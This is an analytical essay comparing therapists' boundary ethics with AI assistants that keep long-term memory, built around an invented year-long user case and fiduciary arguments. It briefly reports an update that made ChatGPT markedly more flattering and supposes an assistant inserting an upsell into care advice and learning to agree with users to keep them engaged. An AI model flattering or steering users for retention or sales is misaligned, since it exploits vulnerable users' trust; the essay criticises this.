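# What the ethics of therapist boundaries can teach personal AI assistants with long memory

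## What are therapist boundaries, and what is an assistant with long memory?

In psychotherapy, a trained professional helps a client with mental distress or difficulties in living, mainly by talking. The work may take a few weeks or many years, and therapists often learn things that the client's own family does not know. That knowledge gives them power over the client. Over roughly a century, the mental health professions have developed norms for how therapists should use that power. These norms cover what other dealings therapists may have with a client, how much they may reveal about themselves, whom they may tell what they hear, and how they should end the work. Clinicians discuss most of these norms as boundaries.

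AI assistants have begun to pose a similar problem. An assistant here means a conversational AI system that one person uses for many purposes over time, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Companion apps, sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support with an AI character, are a different product. Early assistants started every conversation from nothing. Since 2024 the companies that run them, the providers, have added long memory, which stores information about a user and uses it in later conversations. Someone who writes to an assistant most days about work, money, health and family builds up a very broad record, held by a company with its own interests. Whether therapists' norms are useful here depends on why therapists have them.

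### Why therapists keep boundaries

A boundary is the edge of appropriate professional conduct toward a client, and where it lies depends on context. In their 1993 article *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice*, Gutheil and Gabbard suggested that therapists in doubt ask, "Is this what a therapist does?" They also described the "frame" of therapy, meaning the regular appointments of fixed length, the fee and the office. The frame deliberately holds the therapist to stricter rules than the client. A client may turn up late or call the therapist names, and the two will then talk about it, but the therapist may not do either.

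The relationship is lopsided partly because the client does nearly all the telling. Therapists mostly keep quiet about their own finances, love lives and dreams, because sharing them usually burdens the client and leaves less room for the client's own thoughts. As a result, the therapist knows the client's weaknesses, while the client knows almost nothing about the therapist. A therapist could profit from that knowledge in many ways. Gutheil and Gabbard mention trading shares on information from a session.

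Clients are also in a poor position to refuse a therapist's requests. They come to therapy in distress and cannot easily judge whether an odd request is part of the treatment. They also carry over feelings and expectations from earlier relationships to the therapist, which is called transference. The psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard write that almost all patients struggle with an unconscious wish that the therapist be an ideal parent, who will grant what their real parents did not. This claim comes from psychoanalytic experience, not a survey, and therapists of other schools would put it more modestly. But the norm holds even if only some clients see a parent in the therapist, because an invitation from the therapist carries more weight with them than the same words from an acquaintance, and the therapist may not know which clients they are. This does not mean therapists should be cold.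 In the same article, Gutheil and Gabbard call strict abstinence neither desirable nor possible, because frustrating all of a patient's wishes is itself a powerful influence on the patient.

The fee marks the relationship as a service. As Gutheil and Gabbard put it, "This is not love, it's work." In their experience as consultants, trouble starts when therapists stop thinking of therapy as work. Some clinicians go further and hold that the fee is the only material benefit a therapist may take from the work. They reason that a therapist who receives money has no claim on the client's labour, admiration or company.

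These norms are much newer than therapy. Freud compared the analyst to a mirror and a surgeon, yet he sent patients postcards, supported some of them financially, served one a meal and analysed his own daughter. Melanie Klein encouraged a patient to follow her on holiday to the Black Forest, where she analysed him daily on the bed in her hotel room. Such behaviour is no longer acceptable. A wave of American lawsuits over sex between therapists and patients prompted the 1993 article. Juries and licensing boards had come to treat almost any departure from routine as a sign of abuse. Gutheil and Gabbard thought this inference was unsafe and wanted terms that would distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones.

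### Crossings and violations

They use "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for any departure from the usual limits. A boundary violation is a crossing that does harm. But clinicians commonly reserve "crossing" for a departure that does no harm and may help, and this report uses the word in that narrower sense from here on.

In one of their examples of a crossing, a woman who had struggled for years with infertility and had adopted a child unexpectedly conceived and gave birth, and her therapist sent flowers to the hospital. Therapists do not ordinarily send their clients flowers, but this was a decent response to a large event in her life. Their example of a violation is a case from the psychiatrist Robert Simon. A patient who could not pay her bill agreed, at her therapist's suggestion, to clean his office once a week in part payment. She was already returning his library books, and she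 later began fetching his lunch before each session.

The same type of act can harm one patient and help another. Freud once gave a patient a set of his complete works, and afterwards the patient could no longer make productive use of his dreams in the analysis, which Freud blamed on the gift. But a patient with bipolar disorder may cope better after a psychiatrist gives them a layperson's book about the illness. The effect also depends on whether therapist and client can talk about what happened, since discussion often removes the harm. The distinction is therefore humane but hard to apply beforehand, because it depends on an act's effects, which a therapist deciding whether to send the flowers can only predict. Gutheil and Gabbard accordingly end by advising therapists to think about any departure from their usual practice, write down their reasons, and consult a respected colleague.

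The case of the office cleaner is also a dual relationship, in which a professional holds a second role toward the same client, because the therapist had become her employer. (The American Psychological Association prefers the term "multiple relationship".) Therapists also have feelings about clients, and these reactions are called countertransference. In another of the 1993 cases, a therapist handed a crying client a tissue from a tooled leather case and impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see the gift as a bribe, meant to head off the anger just beneath the client's tears.

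Dependency is relying on a helper in a way that weakens the person's own coping or other relationships. Termination is the planned ending of therapy. Abandonment is ending care while the client still needs it, without adequate notice, preparation or referral. Confidentiality is the therapist's ethical duty not to pass on what a client has said. It is broader than privilege, which is a legal right to keep a communication out of court.

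### The written codes

American professional associations turn these norms into codes of ethics, several of which are currently changing. Psychologists work under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), which the association adopted in 2002 and last amended in 2016, effective 1 January 2017. Its five general principles are aspirational, but its numbered standards, including those on multiple relationships, confidentiality and ending therapy, are enforceable, and the association can expel a member who breaks them. The standards apply to psychologists' professional conduct, not their private lives.

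A replacement is slowly being written, and the 2017 text applies until it is finished. According to the International Association of Applied Psychology, the public had 90 days to comment on a first draft, until 19 March 2025. The task force in charge received more than 2,650 comments, including some from 66 groups, and said in a notice carried by the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) that it would release another draft for comment. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when the American Psychological Association's convention programme included a discussion of the current draft.

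The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT, 2026) put a revised code of ethics into force on 1 January 2026. The code binds all members and applicants, and the ethics committee completes an investigation even if the member resigns partway through.

Counsellors appear to be still using the American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics. NBCC (2026), the board that certifies counsellors nationally, reported in January that the association planned a shorter code, with separate guidelines for fast-changing matters such as artificial intelligence, and hoped to adopt it at a board meeting in the fall. The association also promised the final version for fall 2026 on its *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) page, but its press page listed no such release on 28 November 2026.

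### How an assistant remembers

Some therapists have regarded memory as a boundary question. The psychoanalyst Robert Langs held that a therapist who brings up material from a previous session may be intruding on the patient. Gutheil and Gabbard report that most clinicians find this extreme, since therapy depends on continuity between sessions. Therapists also cannot help remembering, whereas an assistant remembers only what engineers have designed it to remember.

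The language model at the centre of an assistant writes each reply from the text in front of it, which engineers call its context. The context holds the provider's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever else the surrounding software has put there. Once a conversation ends, the model itself retains nothing of it. Long memory is therefore a kind of bookkeeping: software writes something down, and in a later conversation it places the note in the context. (Training is a separate matter. With a certain setting on, OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models, which changes the model for everyone.)

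The simplest notes are facts that the user asks the system to keep. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, dates the first version to April 2024. A user could write "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the system would add a line to a list. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of the same feature. Such lists omit anything the user doesn't think to save, and entries become outdated, as the Singapore one does after July.

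So providers moved to automatic extraction, where software picks out facts from ordinary conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and gathers what may be useful later. Anthropic's system does this while the user is still typing. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from Anthropic, gives the example of someone who mentions that a project deadline has moved to September. The next conversation starts from the new date, even though the user never asked for it to be remembered. This is convenient, but a passing remark can enter the record without the user deciding to save it.

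Next the software arranges the facts into some kind of profile. ChatGPT's current version, which OpenAI began to release in June 2026, keeps a synthesis of many conversations and revises it as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Claude's memory used to be a summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours, but it is now a set of short files, one for each topic.

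A profile leaves out most of what a user has written. Retrieval makes up for this by searching stored conversations for passages relevant to the current question and giving them to the model. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude shows the search in the chat as it happens, with links to the older conversations. Retrieval can also draw on information the user never told the assistant. ChatGPT can use a connected Gmail account. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets Gemini use a subscriber's email, calendar, photos, search history and YouTube history, and Google promises insights about "your relationships, and people in your world".

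The last step is insertion, in which the software adds the profile and the retrieved passages to the context, and the model uses that context to write its answer. OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the reply is a tourist itinerary. With memory, it reflects preferences that the request didn't mention. It favours wildlife and photography, specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning, and avoids food halls because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone.

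### What users can see, change and delete

All three providers let users see and change what the system has stored, though to different degrees. The table is based on their help pages from 2026, as they stood in November for Claude, October for ChatGPT, and mostly March for Gemini.

| Assistant | What the user can see | What the user can change | What can remain after the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
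| Claude, from Anthropic | Every topic file, in full | Edit or delete a topic; pause or reset all memory; turn memory off for one chat | Memory entries made from that chat |
| ChatGPT, from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* | A summary that omits some details; sources under some replies | Correct the summary; delete saved memories; turn memory off; use a temporary chat | A saved memory made from that chat |
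| Gemini, from Google | Saved facts; usually a label when a reply has used them | Edit or delete saved facts; disconnect apps; turn personalisation off for one chat | The same information in a connected app, such as an email |

Users are most likely to be wrong about what the last column covers. In each of these products, the contents of a painful conversation may remain after the user deletes it, though the user would naturally assume they were gone. ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" button, which makes the topic less likely to come up but leaves the source in place. OpenAI says that to remove a fact completely, the user must delete the saved memory, the chat where it first appeared and every other copy, including those in files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. ChatGPT can still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk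 situations when memory is off.

Providers also differ in how they handle intimate facts. By default, Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects out of Claude's memory. Users can opt in to having them saved, and then see a notice each time this happens. Even then, Anthropic excludes a few items, such as criminal history and immigration status. OpenAI tells users that memory may include sensitive information they share, and recommends a temporary chat without personalisation to those who don't want this.

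### A year with an assistant

Denise Kowalczyk is an invented user. She is 46, keeps the books for a plumbing wholesaler in Toledo, Ohio, and is married to Paul. Her assistant is also invented, but each of its memory functions exists in at least one of the three products above.

In January, a woman subscribes to an AI assistant for help with spreadsheets. She tells it to remember that she likes short answers. Without being asked, it also saves where she works, that her manager's name is Greg, and that his emails upset her.

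In March a doctor diagnoses Denise's mother, Irene, with dementia. The assistant does not save this at first, and a notice offers to include sensitive topics in memory. Denise accepts because she is tired of explaining the situation each time. By the end of April the entries cover Irene's medication, Denise's bad sleep and the antidepressant Denise has started taking. In May she connects her email and calendar so that the assistant can draft messages to her brother about the cost of care, and she starts using it for the household budget. One of its replies about Irene's care ends by recommending the provider's more expensive plan.

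By July, Denise is writing to the assistant most nights after Paul has gone to bed, often for an hour and largely about him. Her father used to take her calls at that time of night, and she tells the assistant that it listens the way he did. She no longer rings her friend Lorraine on Sundays. When the assistant suggests that she call Lorraine or see a counsellor, Denise answers that she wants no more advice like that, and the software saves this as a preference.

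In September, with Paul sitting next to her, she asks the assistant to suggest a restaurant for their wedding anniversary. It searches her past chats, finds the July conversations, and suggests somewhere quiet, given how tense things have been at home. Paul reads the reply. That evening she deletes the July chats, but this doesn't remove a separate entry about her marriage that the software made in July.

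She and Paul separate in November, and Paul's lawyer asks for her conversations with the assistant. In December the provider announces it will retire the model she has used all year. The new model will use the same memory entries, but its replies strike her as brisk when she tries it, and she thinks about closing the account. Before deciding, she exports her data and finds the entry about her marriage in the file.

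## How far does the comparison between a therapist and an assistant hold?

Denise's assistant is not her therapist, and she never asked it to be. The case for comparing the two rests on the position that each comes to occupy in someone's life. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Therapists have boundary duties because their clients tell them a great deal, learn little in return, and are vulnerable to their power. A licence does not create these duties.
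2. People who use an assistant with long memory are in much the same position as those clients.
3. Someone therefore owes these users some duties of the same kind.

The conclusion leaves open who owes the duties and which ones they are.

### Is an unequal relationship enough?

Clinical writing supports the claim about therapists. In *Patient-Therapist Boundary Issues*, Gabbard (2005) argues that because a client pays a professional for a service, there is a permanent difference in power between them, and the professional has a fiduciary duty to act loyally for the client. Therapists who think of therapy as a meeting of equals have the same duty, because they are also paid. A licence mainly determines who may practise and who hears complaints. If a man with no training called himself a counsellor, listened to a client's troubles for a year and then borrowed her savings, he would wrong her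 much as a psychologist would.

But many unequal relationships carry no such duties. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of employers, who have wide discretion over things that matter greatly to their workers but are not their fiduciaries. According to Lange, a fiduciary relationship also requires an undertaking, meaning that one party has agreed, in words or through its conduct, to serve the other's interests, and the other reasonably relies on this. Therapists give such an undertaking when they take on a client. The first premise therefore needs to include this condition, and the question is then whether a provider gives a similar undertaking.

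Lange thinks the provider gives this undertaking through the design of its product. An assistant that offers advice or support attentively and with concern invites people to rely on it, and fiduciary law often holds a party to such an invitation even when the contract disclaims it. The strength of the undertaking depends on what the provider built the system for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long the provider intends people to use it. Companion apps score highly on all of these. Lange argues that a general-purpose assistant does too, once someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal information.

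This is the argument's weakest step. A friendly manner is poor evidence of a promise to act in someone's interest, since hotel receptionists are attentive without making one. Memory is better evidence. When the provider showed Denise a notice offering to include sensitive topics in memory, it was inviting her to confide in its product for her own benefit. It could hardly say afterwards that it had agreed to nothing about how it would use what she confided.

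The second premise holds up better. Users disclose a great deal and cannot see the provider's training data, tests or plans, so they cannot check whether the system works in their interest. They can change their settings, withhold information or leave, but, as Lange points out, none of this protects them from decisions the provider makes for its own reasons.

The duty that Gabbard ties to the fee seems to apply even when people pay nothing for their assistant, as many do. Gabbard regards free therapy as a warning sign. Patients who don't pay may wonder what they owe the therapist instead, and may feel they have no right to be angry. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) notes that users of assistants give the provider data and attention, which may be worth more to the provider than users would think fair if they knew.

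### Where the two differ

The most obvious difference is that the assistant's user has not sought treatment. Many therapists believe that progress depends on a "therapeutic alliance", which *The Ethics of Automating Therapy* (Burley, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes as a bond of trust and respect together with agreement on goals and tasks. Denise agreed to no such goals, so norms that exist to make treatment work have no purpose in her case. A therapist may end a session on the hour even when the client is upset, and the two can discuss it next time, but an assistant that stopped halfway through a household budget would only inconvenience the user. Norms against exploitation don't depend on treatment. A provider's description of its product also doesn't determine how people use it. Burley and colleagues report that tens of thousands of apps claim some mental health benefit but escape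 regulation by not claiming to be medical therapies.

An assistant also has no clinical training, licence or supervisor, so a safeguard is missing while the risk remains. Their absence also makes it harder for an assistant to depart from the rules as a therapist can. Gabbard would have a therapist return the embrace of a sobbing, bereaved patient, and avoid humour with a patient who feels mocked by it. Such exceptions depend on observing the patient in person. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about health advice. An assistant lacks the subtle signals that a clinician picks up, so advice tailored to an anxious user's symptoms could do harm.

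Many boundary rules are meant to keep therapists from acting on their own desires. Gabbard describes therapists who badly need their patients' love and come to believe that the need is the patient's. An assistant may have no needs. Earp and colleagues assume that current systems feel nothing, and observe that they work without fatigue or self-interest. If so, an assistant does not need rules against gratifying itself at the user's expense, but its provider, which wants revenue, still does.

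Lange argues that the provider's conflict of interest is harder to contain than a human professional's. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, so a firm or regulator can separate the two. But if a company trains its model partly on whether people keep coming back, its commercial interest helps shape the advice. The conflict comes from training on measures tied to retention or sales. Lange sees none in training on signals that track whether users benefit, and treats user satisfaction as an imperfect measure of benefit, which becomes disloyal only when a company knows it is misleading and leaves it uncorrected to protect engagement. Denise could see the sales pitch when her assistant recommended the more expensive plan at the end of a reply about her mother's care, but she could not have detected a slight tendency to agree with her, learned because users who hear agreement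 stay longer.

Scale is another difference. A therapist and client work out their own way of dealing with each other, whereas a provider serves millions of people and can change how its assistant treats all of them with one update. It can also see patterns that no therapist could, such as a slow decline over months that shows up only across many users. Lange concludes that providers have a duty to look for such patterns, and that a provider that could have found one but didn't try is at fault even if it could not have prevented the harm. But Lange acknowledges that looking requires closer observation of users, which gives the provider still more power over them. A therapist's duty of care doesn't require this kind of surveillance, so the comparison gives little help in deciding how much is acceptable.

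### Who controls the other side of the conversation?

The provider's control over the assistant weakens the comparison most. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered" and compare them to familiar arrangements with a third party in the background, such as the insurance company behind a doctor or the parents who employ a nanny. Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that these comparisons understate the problem.

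People in personal relationships expect commitment, safety in confiding, and repair after a quarrel. Lange argues that these expectations depend on three conditions. Independence means that what each party contributes comes from within the relationship rather than from an outsider's specifications. Non-control means that no outsider can decide at will how either party responds. Non-substitutability means that no outsider can replace, rebuild or remove one of the parties while the relationship formally continues. A relationship cannot support the expectations without meeting these conditions, though meeting them isn't enough to make it valuable.

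Friendships, therapy and even casual relationships meet all three. A café manager sets a barista's hours, menu and uniform, but not the barista's manner with a regular customer. A clinic can set the fee and session length, but it cannot change a therapist's temperament overnight, and if it assigns a new therapist, the client knows that a new relationship has begun.

An AI companion meets none of the conditions. The provider sets its tone and limits, can change them without anyone's consent, and can replace the underlying model while keeping the chat history. Users can choose a name or a personality, but only within a range that the provider sets and may change. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed sexually explicit roleplay, and users came back to companions they described as cold or as a different person. General-purpose assistants can change in the same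 way. OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days. Users could not prevent or reverse either change from within their conversations.

Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". A provider has it when it can change how the AI interacts from outside the conversation, where the user cannot hold it to account. Lange illustrates this with the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides below Roxane's balcony and gives Christian the words that win her love. If Roxane found out, she would know whom to blame, but a complaint to Christian would still not reach Cyrano.

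Lange objects to holding this power while designing a product to cultivate the expectations of a personal relationship, not to the power itself. Lange calls this combination *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a weighty reason against it which other reasons may outweigh. The argument starts from the principle that people who deliberately lead others to rely on them take on obligations. If a financial firm scripts every step by which its advisers win clients' trust, it owes those clients something, regardless of the small print. Suppose the firm also pays fair compensation, gives notice of changes and keeps every contract, but goes on producing deep personal reliance while remaining free to reassign the adviser at any time. Lange thinks something is still wrong, because the firm encourages expectations that its own structure cannot support.

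Lange names three consequences. In "normative hollowing", the system responds to a user's distress with concern and asks about it again weeks later, but nobody in the conversation has committed to anything. In "displaced vulnerability", the user makes herself vulnerable to one party, while another party outside the conversation decides what comes of it. In "structural irreconcilability", an update feels like a betrayal, but nobody in the conversation can apologise for it, and even restoring the old version would only be another product decision.

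The most likely objection is that users know they are talking to an AI. Lange replies that the design produces the expectations whatever users believe, and that providers intend it to. This is only partly convincing, because a design can cause an expectation without making it reasonable. Films, for example, make people cry over characters who don't exist. Lange accepts that novelists fully control characters whom readers love, but answers that fiction doesn't build a relationship through sustained, two-way engagement. Long memory strengthens that answer, because if an assistant has asked Denise about Irene every week since March, she has some reason to expect it to ask next week.

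Lange argues that terms of service also do not release providers from obligations that arise from the experience they designed, just as advisers who cultivate a client's trust cannot escape their duties by writing that they intend no fiduciary relationship. In the nanny comparison, parents can ask for a stricter bedtime but cannot specify the nanny's whole way of being with the child. If they dislike the nanny's temperament, they have to hire someone else. Finally, power is unequal in many ordinary relationships too, but there the stronger party takes part in the relationship and bears some of the consequences of changing it. A provider changes millions of conversations through one policy and loses no relationship of its own.

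Lange's argument is mainly about companion apps, and it is weaker for assistants like Denise's. Her provider meant to sell help with everyday tasks, and she made the assistant a confidant herself. Lange holds that a provider that can foresee such use must either design the assistant to disengage from it or accept the obligations that come with allowing it. Lange also says that doctors and lawyers take responsibility for a vulnerability the client already has, while companion apps help to create one. Denise's troubles began with her mother's illness and her marriage, so her provider is somewhere between the two. The argument does not apply to a model that runs on the user's own computer, under the user's control.

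Lange may also overrate what people can settle within a relationship. Gabbard, who has seen more than 150 therapists involved in serious boundary violations, reports that the predatory ones typically deny having done any harm. Their patients gain little from being able to confront them, and need a licensing board. Lange's own remedies also come from outside the conversation. They include independent review of updates that affect established users, advance notice of changes in personality, limits on making money from intimate disclosures, and no promises such as "I'll always be here for you" unless the provider commits to keeping them. Lange's argument does mean that the duties have to fall on the company behind the assistant, whereas a therapist's code binds the therapist.

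### Norms that depend on the role

Earp and colleagues offer a psychological account in which people judge conduct by what a relationship is supposed to do, and most of what relationships do falls under four functions. Care means meeting someone's needs without expecting a particular return. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of them. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and discourages others. Close friends are supposed to care for each other without keeping accounts, while a shop and its customers may keep accounts and need not care for each other. In a sample of Americans, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than the two parties' social closeness or genetic relatedness did.

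The same reply can therefore be right in one role and wrong in another. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot declines to discuss personal matters and suggests looking elsewhere for help. This might be a sensible limit for a mathematics tutor, but it looks like a fault in a mental health screening tool.

An assistant that is by turns a tool, an adviser and a friend needs different norms for each role. In January Denise was a customer with a spreadsheet, and an advertisement for a better plan would have been unremarkable. By May she was asking how to look after her mother, and the sales pitch in the reply was out of place for the same reason it would be in therapy, which combines care with authority inside a paid arrangement. Earp and colleagues suggest giving a system one clearly defined main role with limited secondary ones, and perhaps letting users decide how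 far to combine them. That would suit a tutor better than a product marketed as able to do everything.

Their model describes what people expect, and they note that it doesn't show whether those expectations are right. Someone who expects a friend's loyalty from a commercial product may be mistaken. The model can identify which norms users will bring to a conversation, but whether a provider must honour them depends on what the provider has invited users to rely on.

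### Friend, doctor or fiduciary?

Earp and colleagues find paid care by a nurse or therapist a closer and less troublesome comparison than friendship, because everyone involved expects a fee. Friendship seems a natural model, since Denise talks to her assistant much as she used to talk to Lorraine, but friends don't charge for listening, and each is vulnerable to the other. Friendship would also permit an assistant too much, since friends ask each other for favours and unload their own worries, and a company could exploit both habits.

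Medicine offers firmer rules on competence, consent and confidentiality, but the comparison with doctors is weaker on authority. Doctors now share more decisions with patients, yet patients still consult them for a judgement about what is good for their health. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe has not asked for that kind of judgement.

The fiduciary model keeps the professional's loyalty but leaves out the treatment. Its best-known version for technology companies comes from the law professor Jack Balkin. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin seeks to protect digital privacy while staying consistent with the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech. He argues that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties similar to the care, confidentiality and loyalty that doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients.

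Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that such companies could be loyal to their users. They argue that the directors of a public company already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders. As long as advertisers are the only paying customers, Facebook has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen add that Facebook supplies a communications network, not expert judgement, and that most users don't understand what it collects. They also argue that talk of loyalty could distract lawmakers from Facebook's business model and market dominance.

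In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) answers the objection that duties to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors must pursue profit within the legal limits on the company. If the law gave companies duties to their users, directors would have to ensure compliance, and a director who knowingly let a company break its obligations could be liable even if profits rose. Asset managers already owe duties to their clients, and Tuch finds no sign that courts or firms in that industry consider these incompatible with duties to shareholders.

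Tuch seems right about the law, but the worry about incentives remains. A company can obey a vague duty while doing as little as possible for users, so much depends on who could enforce it. Assistants also differ from Facebook in ways that support Balkin's argument. Many users pay for them directly, and assistants give individual advice, which they need some personal information to do well. The complaint about consent still applies fully, though, when users can delete a painful chat but its contents stay in memory.

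Two proposals from 2026 apply the idea to assistants. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a company that designs its product to behave like a human adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. The assistant should act in the user's best interest, protect private information and disclose conflicts. For example, an assistant on a platform funded by payday lenders should disclose that funding when someone asks about small-business loans. Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot have duties by saying that the companies would bear them. In response to the charge of paternalism, Erickson would still let a fiduciary assistant answer a question about vaping, perhaps with a warning. The proposal does not settle where to draw the line between information and harm.

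Lange's fiduciary paper is stricter about conflicts of interest. A provider should remove a conflict if it can, and otherwise keep it from affecting decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If neither works, the provider has to stop the conflicted activity. Lange argues that providers owe users not only loyalty but also care, candour about important changes, and good faith, which limits the acceptable reasons for changing a product. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them, announces the change, and expects to lose business as a result. Lange still counts this as a breach, because users never authorised the company to improve them. Erickson, who wants an assistant to consider a user's wellbeing as a whole, would presumably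 be more sympathetic to the company.

Lange answers Khan and Pozen mainly by claiming less than Balkin. The duties would cover only assistants that people use over a long period, would work through rules inside the company, and would supplement regulation and competition law. This makes the proposal easier to defend, but it is still rather abstract. A duty of loyalty would forbid Denise's provider from selling what she wrote in July, but the designers would still have to decide whether the assistant should draw on those conversations in September, when she asked for a restaurant while Paul sat next to her. Therapists have had to make that kind of judgement for a century and have recorded many of their mistakes.

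## What goes wrong when one assistant holds several roles at once?

When Denise's assistant advised her about her mother's care and then gave her a sales pitch, it took on a second role as a salesperson. Therapists sometimes hold second roles too, and psychologists have a written test for when this is allowed.

### The psychologists' test

Under standard 3.05 of the American Psychological Association's code, multiple relationships include a second role toward a client, a relationship with someone close to the client, and a promise to take up another role later. Psychologists must avoid these only if they could reasonably expect the relationship to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it otherwise risks exploiting or harming the client. Multiple relationships without such a risk "are not unethical". A psychologist who sings in the same large choir as a client can probably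 stay in it. The therapist who had a patient clean his office to pay off her bill would fail both tests, because he had come to want her labour, which could impair his objectivity, and she was in no position to complain, which left her open to exploitation.

The test is what a psychologist could have foreseen, so a relationship can fail it before any harm occurs. Some risks are unforeseen, for example when a client starts dating the psychologist's brother. The psychologist then has to take reasonable steps to resolve the situation in the client's interest.

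Standard 3.06 covers conflicts of interest, which can arise without a second relationship with the client. Psychologists must decline a professional role if their financial, personal or other interests could reasonably be expected to impair their work or expose the client to harm or exploitation. A psychologist who holds shares in a haulage firm should not assess whether its injured drivers are fit to return to work, even if the psychologist has never met them.

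Other professional codes are stricter or looser. Ken Pope's *Dual Relationships, Multiple Relationships, & Boundary Decisions*, an online collection of codes and guides, includes the American Psychoanalytic Association's rule that any financial dealings with a patient beyond payment for therapy are unethical. The American Association of Christian Counselors, whose members often belong to the same churches as their clients, holds that dual relationships are not necessarily wrong unless they are exploitative. But the counsellor must prove that a particular one is justified.

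### Why a second role does harm

*Dual Role Relationships: What Makes Them So Problematic?* (Kitchener, 1988) uses role theory from social psychology to explain the danger. A role brings expectations about how each person will behave, and obligations to go with them. Trouble becomes more likely as the expectations of two roles grow less compatible. If the patient who cleaned her therapist's office turned up late, she could expect him to respond with curiosity as her therapist and with a reprimand as her employer. When the obligations of the roles diverge, the professional's loyalties divide and judgement suffers. This therapist ought to have helped his patient stand up for herself, but he also had her fetch his lunch. The risk of exploitation also rises with the professional's power and prestige, because the client is less able to object.

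Kitchener's account helps separate two problems in Denise's case. The first is a slight clash of expectations, because she uses her assistant for spreadsheets by day and for her troubles at night. The short answers she asked for in January suit a question about a formula, but they could make a reply about her marriage sound curt. This is a nuisance, but the obligations don't diverge, because the assistant is supposed to help Denise in both roles. The second problem is the sales pitch, where the obligations do diverge because the provider gains if she buys the more expensive plan, whether or not it helps her mother.

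### Gottlieb's model, worked through

*Avoiding Exploitive Dual Relationships* (Gottlieb, 1993) gives psychologists a procedure to use before they add a second relationship to an existing one. They rate the existing relationship from the client's point of view on three scales. Power ranges from almost none, as between peers, to profound personal influence. Duration ranges from a few contacts to many years. Termination ranges from a definite end to no agreement about when, or whether, the relationship will end. If power is high, contact is long and the end is indefinite, the psychologist should not add the second relationship. Otherwise, the psychologist rates the proposed relationship the same way, checks whether the two roles conflict as Kitchener describes, consults a colleague, and finally discusses the matter with the client.

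Suppose that in August Denise also starts using her assistant to shop for her mother. She orders a pill dispenser with an alarm, and then sets up a monthly delivery of supplies. Her assistant now has three roles:

| Role | Power over Denise | Duration | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tool | Low, since she can check a formula herself | Regular use since January | Each task ends, but the arrangement doesn't |
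| Confidant | High, since she relies on it at her lowest moments | Most nights by July | No agreed end |
| Shopping agent | Low for one pill dispenser, higher for standing orders | Minutes, or indefinite for standing orders | Clear for one purchase, none for standing orders |

If the confidant is the existing relationship, the first step already rules out any further role, even ordering the pill dispenser. The assistant has a lot of power, the contact is long by Gottlieb's standards or soon will be, and nobody has agreed when it will end. This result is hard to accept, because Denise would have to explain her mother's condition again to another product, and it is unclear what that would protect her from.

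Part of the difficulty is that Gottlieb was writing for a professional who stops to think before taking on a second role. Denise's assistant became her confidant over many evenings, without anyone deciding that it should. The provider made the only real decision when it designed a product to do all these things for everyone. Many users will never confide in it, so the combination of roles that is risky for Denise is harmless for a man who wants help with invoices and running shoes.

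The termination scale is also of little use, because almost nobody arranges with an assistant when they will stop using it. And rating each role separately understates the provider's power. A shopping agent that has only Denise's address has little influence over her, but one that shares a memory with her confidant could have a record that she buys things when she feels guilty about her mother. Consulting a colleague has no real equivalent inside a conversation, though a provider could have someone outside the sales team review each new combination of roles before release.

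Gottlieb's insistence on the client's point of view also applies to assistants. A provider that thinks it sells a productivity tool would rate its power over users as low, and in Denise's case it would be wrong. But Gottlieb's procedure treats a second role that serves the client much like one that serves somebody else. Some therapists have criticized boundary rules in general for the same reason.

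### The defence of dual relationships

Arnold Lazarus, a founder of behaviour therapy, was among the best known of them. In *How Certain Boundaries and Ethics Diminish Therapeutic Effectiveness* (1994) he argued that therapists who put protection from lawsuits ahead of humane treatment fail their clients. He had played tennis with some clients, gone for long walks with others and accepted small gifts, and he thought this had often helped.

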